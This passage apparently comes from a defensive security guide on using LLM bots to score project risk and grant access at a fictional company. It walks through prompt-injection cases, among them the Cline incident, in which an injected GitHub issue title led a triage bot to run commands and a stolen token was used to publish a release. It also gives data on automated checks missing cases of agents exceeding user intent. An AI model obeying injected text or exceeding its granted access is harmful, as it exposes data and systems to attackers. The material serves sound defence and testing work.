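Another common proposal is to ask more than one model. How much this helps depends on how the code combines the answers. Suppose three models rate the payroll export and an injected comment fools one of them, giving scores of 68, 68 and 10. The average is 49, which is low enough for a waiver. The median and the highest score are both 68, but if the comment had fooled two of the models, only the highest score would still be 68.

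The table compares ways of combining three models, assuming that they make mistakes independently and that each model on its own sends 5% of harmless projects to review.

| Rule | Waivers won by an attack that fools each model 30% of the time | Waivers won by an attack that fools each model 70% of the time | Harmless projects sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 30% | 70% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 78% | 0.7% |
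| Waive only if all three agree | 3% | 34% | 14% |

A majority vote among three models removes random errors well but makes a strong attack slightly more successful. Requiring all three to agree is much safer, but it sends nearly three times as many harmless projects to review as a single model does.

These figures are too optimistic because the models all read the same text. If one model accepts a false claim about anonymous totals, the others probably will too, since nothing in the document contradicts it. If every model failed on the same documents, a vote would change nothing. Injected commands can also work on several models, as the public competition attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark did. Running one model several times helps a little. In the tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, a second run would have caught about a quarter of Claude Code's mistaken approvals. But an attacker who knew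 about the second run could revise the text until it passed both.

A critic such as Slack's can expose hallucinations and careless readings of the evidence, but it has the same limitation if it relies on the same untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues note that a model that screens for injections is itself vulnerable to injection.

A second model is more useful when it reads sources that the project owner can't edit. Dunmore could have one model score the project from the inventory, network configuration and data classification alone. If that model returns 65 and the one that read the design document returns 20, a reviewer should find out why. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as an outdated inventory entry. For a new service with almost no records, the second model would have little information, and a person would have to read the document.

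## Bots that grant access or run commands

Dunmore's triage bot can do more damage than its project bot because it has permissions of its own. A bad score from the project bot lets one project skip a review, but if the triage bot wrongly grants access to the payroll database, the requester can start copying salaries within seconds. An attacker who controls such a bot may also be able to use its permissions for something unrelated to the message it was reading.

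OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, recommends working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before anyone else has to make an independent decision. The worst a bot that only advises can do is give bad advice, but a bot that grants access can grant anything its account permits. If Dunmore lets that account add anyone to any group because that was the easiest setup, the bot could give a stranger administrator rights, even if it has only ever granted access to a design tool.

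### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than LLMs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Customers shared a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write in that directory.

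Hardy calls the compiler a **confused deputy** because it held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to keep them apart. It should have used the customer's authority to write the customer's output, and the operating system would then have refused the write.

Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the compiler would have needed a list of every sensitive file, updated whenever Tymshare added another. Tymshare's engineers instead let programs choose which authority to use for each action, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler could not use it on the billing records.

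An LLM bot is easier to confuse than the compiler, because the text it reads can influence which action it takes as well as which file it uses. A good remedy for a search bot is to run each search with the permissions of the person asking. That doesn't work for access requests, because people request access they don't have. The authority has to come from the resource's owner, who either approves the request or has already agreed to a policy that covers it. The bot only needs permission to pass the request on.

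### The Cline incident

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool with more than 5 million users. The company had added a bot to its GitHub repository to sort issues, which are public bug reports and requests. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the bot put the issue's title into a prompt for Claude, which could run commands on the machine handling the job. The company later called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

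The bot's GitHub permissions allowed it to read the repository and write to issues, but not to publish software. But it shared a cache (files saved to speed up later jobs) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Adnan Khan explained in *Clinejection* (2026) that an attacker who ran code through the bot could tamper with this cache and steal the publishing job's credentials. Those credentials would also have let the attacker publish the version that ordinary users install.

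Bargury later found traces of a real attack in a public archive of GitHub activity (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). The following timeline combines the three accounts.

| Date | Event | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the bot | Cline |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately and gets no reply | Khan |
| January 27 | An unknown account files an issue with an injected title | Bargury |
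| January 31 to February 3 | The nightly publishing job fails in a way that suggests tampering | Khan |
| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm token | Cline |
| February 10 | An anonymous emailer claims to hold working credentials, and Khan alerts Cline | Khan |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every token | Khan |
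| February 17 | Someone uses the remaining token to publish a new version, and Cline replaces it about eight hours later | Cline |

The unauthorised release appeared on npm, a service that distributes JavaScript software, and affected only Cline's command-line tool. It also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, but made no other changes to the program. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of affected computers may be lower, since automated systems also download packages and one computer can download a package more than once.

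Cline considers OpenClaw harmless. Snyk is more cautious in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), because OpenClaw can run commands and read files, and so would be useful to an intruder who could send it instructions. Snyk also points out that the stolen credentials could have let an attacker publish a malicious update to Cline's much more widely used editor extension. Cline checked the extension's releases and found none that it hadn't authorised.

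### What is known about the attacker

Khan demonstrated the first step on a copy of Cline's repository, where the model ran his code in every attempt. He did not test the attack on the original repository. He based his account of the later steps on Cline's configuration and his earlier work with the same caching technique.

Bargury's evidence indicates that Khan's article did not prompt the attack, although the release came eight days after his disclosure. The attacker's issue appeared 13 days before the article, and its title copied tests that Khan had left visible in his public copy of the repository. The attacker later deleted the scripts behind the attack, so the path from the issue to the stolen token can only be inferred, though the inference is strong.

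Bargury also infers that the attacker was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, because the added software was legitimate and the same account had recently probed a New Relic test repository that invited such attempts. These facts don't prove the motive, and Bargury did not identify the person behind the account.

### The change that would have broken the chain

If the bot hadn't been able to run commands, the attack would have failed at its first step. An injected title could still have produced a wrong label or a misleading comment, but a maintainer could have corrected either. Sorting issues doesn't require running commands, and Cline has decided that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no command access.

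Other changes would have stopped only part of the attack. Without the shared cache, the attacker could not have reached the publishing credentials this way, but strangers could still have run commands on the triage machine and stolen the key that Cline used to pay for Claude. Deleting the right npm token on February 9 would have prevented the release but not the earlier theft. A prompt reply to Khan would also have worked, since Cline had 26 days between his report and the attacker's issue.

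Cline's failed clean-up is a warning for Dunmore. Cline's staff checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens, but the stolen token still worked. Cline now tests whether revoked credentials still work. It had also required maintainers to approve production releases, but the person with the token could publish directly to npm without approval.

### A procedure for access requests

Dunmore can keep an LLM in its access channel without letting the model decide who gets access.

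1. **Take identity from the platform.** Code reads the user ID and home workspace that Slack attaches to the message, then finds that person in the staff directory. It ignores any name, job title or approval in the text.
2. **Let the model translate the request into a named role.** The model reads the message and picks a role and duration from a fixed catalogue. It can ask the requester a question if the message is unclear.
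3. **Let fixed policy decide eligibility.** Code checks whether this person's job, team and employment status allow them to have the role.
4. **Require the resource owner's approval for sensitive roles.** Code finds the owner in the company's inventory, never in the message.
5. **Make every grant expire.** The software that adds the person to a group also removes them at the end of the period.

Like the checks in CaMeL and FIDES, the policy in step 3 limits what can happen regardless of what the model has read. The bot's account should have no permission to change groups. A separate access service holds that permission and repeats the checks before it acts, in line with OpenAI's advice to place each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls.

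Expiry limits the damage from mistakes that get past the other steps. If Dunmore grants 20 requests a month for eight hours each, about 0.2 grants are in force at any moment, on average. If the grants never expired, 240 would be in force after a year, and an intruder who stole one of those accounts would also gain its old access. Mukherjee reports in *Introducing Paladin* that Opal, which sells access-management software, found that 43.5% of the access granted on its platform had gone unused for more than 90 days.

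### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI built an internal service called AccessManager to control access to its research systems. The company's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) explains that employees search the service for a resource, and GPT-4 suggests roles that would give them access to it. The suggestions are meant to lead people to a narrow role, since someone who doesn't know which roles exist may request a broad one that is sure to work.

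Policies name the people who can approve each role. Access to storage that contains model weights, the files that make up a trained AI model, requires approval from more than one person, and grants for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. If GPT-4 suggests the wrong role, the employee can notice before requesting it, and an approver can notice afterwards. The description doesn't include an error rate for GPT-4's suggestions.

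### Products that approve requests themselves

Some current products give the model more authority. According to Mehta's *New in Opal*, Opal's AI reviewer, Paladin, can approve, deny or escalate access requests and became available to all of the company's cloud customers in August 2026. Mukherjee describes an early version that inferred a resource's sensitivity partly from its name and considered how substantive the requester's stated reason was, though any employee can now have a chatbot write a substantive reason.

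The current version relies more on records. Opal treats its own data and structured fields from connected systems, such as on-call schedules, as facts. Slack messages are "context, not proof", and a document that names someone as pre-approved can't authorise access by itself. Paladin can use reviewers' comments on past requests to deny a request but never to approve one. This is similar to the rule that untrusted text may raise a risk score but not lower it. Customers can make Paladin's policy stricter but not looser. A person always decides on administrator access.

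These rules are sensible, but a buyer should ask whether ordinary code enforces them or the model has to follow them. A linked ticket can also count as support for a request, but at many companies the requester could have opened that ticket. When Paladin turns down a request that might pass with changes, it can show the requester how to fix it, which helps honest employees but also tells a dishonest one what to write next time.

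Serval's *How to automate access requests directly from the help desk* describes a design closer to Dunmore's. An agent matches a Slack message to a role in a catalogue, fixed rules determine eligibility, and the system can grant low-risk roles automatically. Serval advises customers never to approve sensitive roles this way. It reports that one customer, Together AI, automates 95% of its requests for temporary access, but this figure doesn't show how many of the grants were right. C1 also sells agents that handle approvals, and Okta has announced recommendations for approvers, which could help automate low-risk requests.

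Fixed rules can be wrong too. In Mukherjee's sample rule, code sends a request for a certain kind of Amazon cloud role to a person if the role's name contains "prod", and approves everything else. It would therefore approve a request for a production role without "prod" in its name, and no person would review it. Hardy found the same weakness in checking file names. Dunmore can avoid it by having each owner label their roles as sensitive or not.

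### One request at Dunmore

Suppose Dunmore's catalogue has three roles for the payroll database.

| Role | What it allows | Who is eligible | Approval | Longest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure viewer | See the names of tables and columns | All engineers | Automatic | 30 days |
| Payroll reader | Read names and salaries | Payroll engineers | Database owner | 8 hours |
| Payroll administrator | Change records and add users | Database administrators | Database owner and security team | 2 hours |

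Lena, an engineer who works on the payroll export, writes in the access channel that last night's export failed and that she needs administrator access until she fixes it. Below her message is an approval that appears to come from the security chief, but a colleague posted it after changing his display name.

The code takes Lena's user ID from Slack and identifies her as a payroll engineer. The model reads the thread, treats the forged approval as real, and selects the administrator role for 30 days. The policy rejects the request because Lena isn't a database administrator and the role has a two-hour limit, so the model's serious mistake doesn't change any access.

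The bot then shows Lena the roles she is eligible for, and she requests the reader role. The code forwards her request to the database owner, who asks why the structure viewer isn't enough. Lena explains that the export fails on two records and she has to compare them. The owner approves two hours of access, and the access service removes her from the group when the time is up.

The policy can't correct every mistake. If the model had selected the reader role when Lena needed only the column names, she would have been eligible for it, and only the owner could have noticed that the role was too broad. If someone had wrongly labelled the reader role as low risk, she would have received it automatically. Dunmore therefore has to protect the catalogue and the policy from unauthorised edits as carefully as it protects the database.

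An intruder who had taken over Lena's account would also pass the first three steps. For sensitive roles, Dunmore can require a fresh login with a physical security key, which the intruder probably lacks. The owner can also phone Lena instead of replying in Slack.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A team that is designing several bots needs a quick way to spot the dangerous ones. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

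- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or "another reliable means of validation". Dunmore's original triage bot breaks the rule because it reads messages from anyone in the channel, has access to the system that controls permissions, and grants access without asking anyone. Under the new procedure, the model still reads the messages, but the access service makes the changes, and fixed policy and the resource owner validate them.

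The rule can be hard to apply because some properties are easy to overlook. Someone who looked only at the GitHub permissions of Cline's bot might have counted two, since it read strangers' text and could write to issues but had no direct access to the publishing credentials. The shared cache gave it indirect access to them, which was the third property. External communication is also easy to miss, because a reply containing a link can be enough to leak data, as happened with Slack AI.

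Starting a new session doesn't always clear out a stranger's text, because a bot with long-term memory can carry that text over. Meta's reasoning depends on the new session starting with a fresh context window.

Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' ordinary mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in a response. A false risk score is that kind of misinformation, and at Dunmore it can lead to a waiver, so a risk rater that satisfies the rule may still be unsafe. Meta also warns that people may confirm a warning without reading it, and that human approval is impractical for some background processes.

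### How much human approval helps

Recent evidence suggests that people often approve requests they should refuse. Claude Code normally asked users for approval before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%).

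Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the number of commands blocked only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic used these results to justify a product change. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. A database owner who handles a few requests a week may be more careful. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests people pay more attention to larger decisions than to routine prompts.

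Dunmore can therefore improve its approvals by asking for fewer of them. Suppose employees make 1,000 access requests a month. One approver would see 50 each working day. If Dunmore settles 900 low-risk requests by policy and divides the rest among ten resource owners, each owner sees ten a month and has time to ask a question.

#### What the approver should see

OpenAI's 2026 guide advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service isn't enough. For an access request, code can fill in most of these details from records.

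| The approver needs to know | Where the code finds it |
|---|---|
| Who is asking, and for whom | Slack user IDs and the staff directory |
| What the role allows, such as reading 3,000 people's salaries | The role catalogue |
| What access the person already has | The access service |
| Whether the stated reason is true | Incident records and the on-call schedule |
| When the access will end | The policy |

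The approver should also see the requester's original message, marked as the requester's own words. A model's summary can turn "Lena says her manager agreed" into "Lena's manager agreed", and the approver accepts a claim that nobody checked. The attacks on log summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's study show that a summary can also leave out a fact that should have prompted a refusal.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that decides whether to allow an agent's proposed actions. The check receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to allow something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages that the agent has read, so an instruction hidden in one of them can't reach it directly.

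Even so, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the change's history. Dunmore's approvers could make the same mistake with a manager's vague "fine by me" in a Slack thread. An approval should name the person, the role and the duration, and Dunmore should record it in the access service. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

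The model's recommendation can also influence the approver. Paladin has a monitor mode that recommends a decision but takes no action, and by default it can post the recommendation in Slack, where reviewers see it. If Dunmore used this mode to test whether the model agrees with reviewers, some of the agreement might come from reviewers following the model. Opal lets customers restrict the output to administrators. A fair comparison would need that setting and reviewers who aren't administrators.

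Adding a second approver would raise the share of bad requests caught to only about 25%, if each person caught 13.6%, as the testers did, and their mistakes were independent. The two would probably catch fewer if the second could see that the first had approved, so Dunmore should ask them separately and hide each answer until both have responded.

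## Testing the tool and monitoring it in use

Published results on these defences vary so much with the model, the prompt and the task that Dunmore has to test its own combination. The test should measure how often a manipulated document still gets a waiver and how many honest projects the defences send to review unnecessarily.

### Pairs of real cases

The security team builds the test from past projects that a human reviewer examined, so that it knows the right answer for each.

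1. Choose projects that deserved a review, and recover the documents and records as they stood at the time.
2. Copy each case and add one manipulation to the copy, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Make another copy with harmless text of the same length in the same place.
4. Run every version through the complete tool at least five times, because scores vary between runs.
5. Compare the manipulated copy with the original and with the harmless copy.

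Without the harmless copy, the team could mistake the effect of a longer document for the effect of the manipulation. To test how the tool handles false evidence, the tester adds a claim that the records contradict. To test how it handles an omission, the tester deletes a true statement, such as the line about the vendor.

The complete tool includes text extraction, search, the model and the code that calculates the score. Testing only the model would miss hidden text that the extraction step should have removed, and would count low scores as failures even when the minimum score would have corrected them. The test copy needs its own memory and store of past decisions, or the attack text could end up in the real ones.

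### What to measure

The team measures the change in score, the share of decisions that cross the cut-off of 50, and the errors on clean cases. Four invented results show why the change in score isn't enough on its own.

| Project | Original score | Manipulated score | Change | Escapes review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll export | 68 | 60 | −8 | No |
| Survey tool | 52 | 47 | −5 | Yes |
| Staff directory | 57 | 58 | +1 | No |
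| Customer backup | 93 | 53 | −40 | No |

The average drop is 13 points, but most of it comes from the customer backup, which lost 40 points and still gets a review. The one project that escapes review lost only 5 points, so the test set should contain many projects that normally score between 50 and 65. The 40-point drop still matters, because the same text could get almost any other project past review.

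Clean cases matter because a bot that gave every project a score of 100 would resist every attack and be useless. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes an LLM reviewer at Datadog, which makes monitoring software. The reviewer labels proposed code changes malicious or benign. Its test set, which the team updates every week, contains real attacks, simulated attacks and harmless changes. Its accuracy was above 99.3%, but its balanced accuracy was only above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes the tool catches and the share of harmless ones it passes. If the tool passed nearly all the harmless changes, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% means it missed about 13% of the malicious ones.

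Datadog's early prototype wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. At nearly 10,000 changes a week, that would be about 1,000 false alarms. Six months of work on the prompt and the data cut the rate to 0.03%, or about three a week. A test set of a few hundred cases is too small to measure a rate that low, which is about 1 in 3,300. Live work can provide enough cases. Datadog ran the tool in "shadow mode" for several months while its security teams checked each alert.

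Lamb and colleagues also found that the tool judged very large changes less well, and attackers are known to hide malicious code in them. Dunmore's test set should therefore include some 80-page design documents, with the manipulation on different pages.

### Covering every source and task

The table of sources and sinks from Dunmore's threat model lists ten kinds of source to test. The tester can try six kinds of manipulation on each: direct orders, forged authority, imitated structure, false claims, omissions and padding. With three tasks (scoring projects, granting access and closing alerts), that makes 180 combinations, though some can't occur, such as an omission in a link preview. Poisoned pages and precedents need a separate test, in which the tester plants an entry in the test copy's store and then runs projects that contain no manipulation.

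The model calls cost little. At 100 runs per combination and 10,000 tokens per run, all 180 combinations would use 180 million tokens. At $8 per million input tokens, that is $1,440 plus the cost of the output, so the tests might cost about as much as one human review. Most of the expense is paying people who can write a convincing manipulation.

The team should report each combination separately. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, describes five attacks on an AI agent with an average success rate of 57%. The individual attacks differed widely in success rate and harm, but the average gave the same weight to sending a harmless email to a stranger as to running a malicious program. At Dunmore, an average would also give the same weight to a misrouted request as to a wrongly granted payroll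 role.

### Testers who know the defences

CAISI also tested attacks designed for a particular model. It used AgentDojo and Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time.

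The testers developed their attacks on one random set of tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, so the 81% didn't come from tailoring the text to the test questions. The attacks also worked in three other settings they weren't designed for. Newer models resist such attacks much better, but Dunmore can still use the same method by letting its testers practise on half of its cases and counting only the results on the other half.

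Dunmore needs two groups of testers. One group sees the prompts, the code and the defences, and can revise each attempt after seeing the score. Its results show how well the tool would resist attack once people knew how it worked. The other group gets only what an ordinary project owner gets, including the same number of submissions. Some of its members should be engineers from product teams, because they know how to make a risky design sound routine. For every case, the team records the number of attempts before the first success.

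### Why a list of old attacks gives false comfort

A fixed list of attacks is easy to run and gives reassuring results, but model developers know the same attacks and train against them. Defences that stopped nearly every standard attack in the AgentDojo benchmark failed against adaptive attacks. Similarly, the standard attacks that Li and colleagues tried on Alibaba's PAI-Judge had little effect, but the service gave substantially higher scores when they optimised an answer against it and added a long ending.

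Adding more phrases to the list doesn't solve this. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

Test results also depend on where the attacks come from. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and broke every model at least once. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. If Dunmore collects attacks that worked on an old, cheap model and tries them on a new one, the new model will probably look safer than it is.

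The team can still use the old list of attacks to check whether the tool has got worse. If an attack that failed last month works today, they can look for the change that caused it.

### Official testing guidance

Official guidance supports most of this procedure, although no single document covers all of it. According to Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released version 1.0 of its *AI Testing Guide* in November 2025. The guide has separate tests for direct and indirect prompt injection. The indirect test is closer to Dunmore's problem because the text arrives in documents and messages.

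The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies including CISA (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NCSC, recommends choosing test scenarios from a threat model, sampling several responses to the same prompt and varying the conditions. The agencies also admit that current methods for testing agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and capture only part of real use. They call reliable validation "nearly impossible" where such gaps remain.

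NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft catalogue of attacks and defences, on November 9 and is taking comments until December 18. NIST (2026) says the catalogue focuses on attacks on agents. It could help Dunmore notice a kind of attack its test has missed. Another NIST draft offers a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

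General guides to AI evaluation may not cover attackers. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document available from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes red-team testing (deliberate attempts to break a system). A vendor could follow such a guide carefully without learning whether attackers can manipulate its tool.

David C advises companies to treat prompt injection as a risk they can reduce but not remove, and to consider whether an LLM suits the job if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. Dunmore therefore has to decide what attack success rate it can accept, and how many trials it needs to show that the real rate is lower.

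### What no successes in 100 trials proves

Suppose that testers make 100 attempts on 100 different cases and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 3%, the chance of that result would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%.

An attack that succeeds about 3% of the time is unlikely to fail 100 times in a row, but it could, so 100 failures don't rule out that rate. In general, if *n* independent trials produce no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level.

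| To show that the true rate is below | Trials needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The trials have to be independent. A hundred runs of one text on one document mostly measure how the bot responds to that text, and are weak evidence about other cases. NIST has published statistical methods for measuring uncertainty in AI test results. These can help when a team runs each case several times, but they can't account for attacks that nobody tested.

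The count also starts again after a repair. If the testers succeed on attempt 60 and Dunmore changes the prompt to block that attack, the previous 59 failures were against the old version of the tool.

### Retry limits

A small success rate becomes a large one if the attacker can keep trying. With a 2% chance each time, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

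| Attempts allowed | True rate of 2% | True rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 6% | 9% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 78% |

A bot that resisted all 100 test attacks could therefore still fail against 78% of people who make 50 attempts each. Limiting each person to three attempts cuts that to 9% without improving the model.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, every attack would almost certainly have worked at least once, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance. An attacker who revises the text after each rejection could also do better than the formula predicts. Dunmore should therefore give its testers as many attempts as a project owner gets and count the cases in which they succeed.

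Retry limits also reduce the number of trials Dunmore needs. Suppose that for every 1,000 projects the bot waives, 20 owners try to hide a serious flaw. On Dunmore's figures, three successes would cancel nearly all of the saving, so the company can tolerate a success rate of up to 15% per owner. If each owner gets three attempts, the tolerable rate is about 5.3% per attempt, and 56 trials without a success are enough to show that the true rate is lower. If each owner gets 50 attempts, the tolerable rate falls to about 0.3% per attempt, and Dunmore needs about 920 trials without a success.

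The bot should send a project to a reviewer when the team submits a fourth version of its document, rather than reject it, because honest teams revise their documents too. The three-version limit has to apply to the project, as identified by the system that will release it. Otherwise three colleagues could get around the limit by taking turns submitting versions. The bot can also tell the team only whether the project needs a review, without showing the score.

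### Auditing waived projects

Some manipulated projects will still get waivers, and a reviewer can find them only by opening them. Suppose that Dunmore audits a random 5% of its waived projects and that ten of the year's waivers involved manipulation. The chance that the audit includes at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The next table applies this to 200 waivers a year, at $2,000 per audit.

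| Share audited | Cost per year | Chance of finding at least one of ten | Chance of finding at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20,000 | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | $40,000 | 65% | 27% |
| 25% | $100,000 | 94% | 58% |
| 50% | $200,000 | 99.9% | 88% |

A 5% audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nobody manipulated the bot. If the audit finds one manipulated project, the best estimate is about 20 in total, although the real number could be much lower or higher. The table's figures hold only if the reviewer recognises the manipulation, which requires checking the document's claims against records instead of only rereading it.

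Dunmore can improve its chance of finding manipulated projects with the same number of audits by targeting some of them. Suppose that 40 of the 200 waived projects were resubmitted or scored between 45 and 49, and that six of the ten manipulated projects are among those 40. Auditing half of that group, or 20 projects, has a 98% chance of finding at least one manipulated project, compared with 65% for 20 audits chosen at random from all the waivers. Dunmore should still keep a few random audits, because an attacker who learns which projects get extra attention can avoid that group.

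### Monitoring the bot in use

Testing covers only the attacks that Dunmore's staff thought of, so the company also needs to monitor real decisions. For each decision, the code saves the exact text the model received, the version of the model and the prompt, the stored entries it retrieved, the model's answer and the final decision. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the full input and output. If someone later edits a Slack message, the bot's copy may be the only record of the original.

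These logs will contain confidential designs, so few people should be able to read them. The bot should not be able to change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

#### Scores that fall after an edit

The clearest sign of manipulation is a score that falls when the document changes but the project doesn't. Suppose the payroll export scores 68, then 61, 54 and 47 as the engineer uploads four versions. Each edit lowers the score by only 7 points, but the total drop is 21, so the code has to compare each version with the first as well as with the previous one.

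The code then checks whether the trusted records changed too. If the engineer removed salaries from the export, the lower score is correct. If only the wording changed, the project goes to a reviewer along with the edited passages. The code can restore the original passages one at a time, rescoring the document after each, to find which edit lowered the score.

#### Patterns across projects

The team should also check whether scores cluster just below the cut-off of 50. If about as many projects usually score 45 to 49 as 50 to 54, a quarter with 24 in the lower group and 6 in the upper would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 quarters. Such a quarter might mean that owners have learned to get below the cut-off without making their projects safer, or that they have learned to build slightly safer projects. An audit of those 24 projects would show which.

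Attackers usually have to refine their text before it works, so failed attempts are useful evidence. David C suggests that failed tool calls could reveal an attack early. At Dunmore, similar signs might be an account that requests three roles it isn't eligible for, or a team whose documents keep triggering the detector.

The team can check the bot's scores against flaws found later. Each time an incident, a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) or a user's report reveals a flaw, the team looks up the score the bot gave that project. Serious flaws are too rare to show a trend quickly, so the team should count moderate ones as well. It also has to allow for the extra scrutiny that reviewed projects get, which makes their flaws easier to find.

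#### Changes to the model

Dunmore reruns its tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the search or the detector. Datadog also reruns its tests on new models, and checks whether new attacks can fool them. A supplier may update a model without changing its name. Dunmore can ask for a version that won't change, where the supplier offers one, and score the same 50 test projects every night to detect unannounced changes.

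The monitoring can fail too. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes a step for validating and protecting monitors. Once a month, someone on Dunmore's security team could submit an invented project containing a known manipulation and check whether it triggers an alarm. Only a few people should know about the test in advance.

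### After a suspected manipulation

The guide from the three US agencies divides incident management into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It mainly concerns AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. A footnote excludes incidents caused primarily by prompt injection, because the attacker's text counts as an instruction. The order of the stages still suits Dunmore. Suppose an analyst finds a passage in a waived project's design document that appears to address the bot.

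1. **Stop the automatic decision.** Hold the launch or revoke the access. If other projects could contain the same text, suspend waivers for that kind of project and send them to reviewers.
2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logged input, every version of the document, the Slack thread and the relevant stored entries before contacting anyone who could edit them.
3. **Test whether the passage mattered.** Run the saved input with and without the passage, several times each, on the same version of the model.
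4. **Have a person make the decision again.** The reviewer works from trusted records and a copy without the passage.
5. **Look for other cases.** Search the logs for similar text, the same author and the same source, and undo any damage to the stores.
6. **Find out how the text got there.** Ask the project's owner, and check whether someone else used their account.
7. **Repair, retest and resume in stages.** Add the passage and several variations to the test set, and restart waivers only after the repaired tool passes.
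8. **Tell the people affected.** These might include the owners of exposed data, the company's lawyers and the supplier of the model.

Step 3 tests whether the passage caused the waiver. If the payroll export scores 46 to 49 with the passage and 66 to 70 without it, the passage caused the waiver. If the score is about 48 either way, the passage had little effect and the team has to look for another cause, such as a false claim or a poisoned precedent. Asking the model why it gave the score can't replace this test.

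Step 6 comes late because an early accusation would warn a guilty person and could also be wrong. The passage might come from a vendor's template, an old test or an intruder using the engineer's account.

The three agencies also define a near-miss, an event that caused no incident but posed a foreseeable risk of one. Dunmore should investigate a manipulation that the minimum score stopped almost as carefully as one that succeeded, because the same text might work on a project with fewer records. The team can rehearse the whole procedure with an invented case and time how long it takes to find every decision that used one altered page.

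### Automating in stages

Brockman recommends introducing an agent for alert triage gradually. It starts with read-only access to resolved alerts, summarises the evidence and recommends an outcome, while a person makes every decision. As confidence grows, the company moves to advisory scanning of code changes, then to triage of live alerts, and finally to automatic closure of narrowly defined false positives. He doesn't specify how much confidence each step requires. The table adapts his sequence to the project bot and lists proposed evidence for each step.

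| Stage | What the bot does | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only review | Scores past projects whose outcome reviewers already know | Acceptable errors on clean cases for every kind of project, including rare ones |
| Advice on new projects | Gives reviewers a score after they have recorded their own | No success in 56 held-out trials by testers who know the defences, with three attempts allowed in use |
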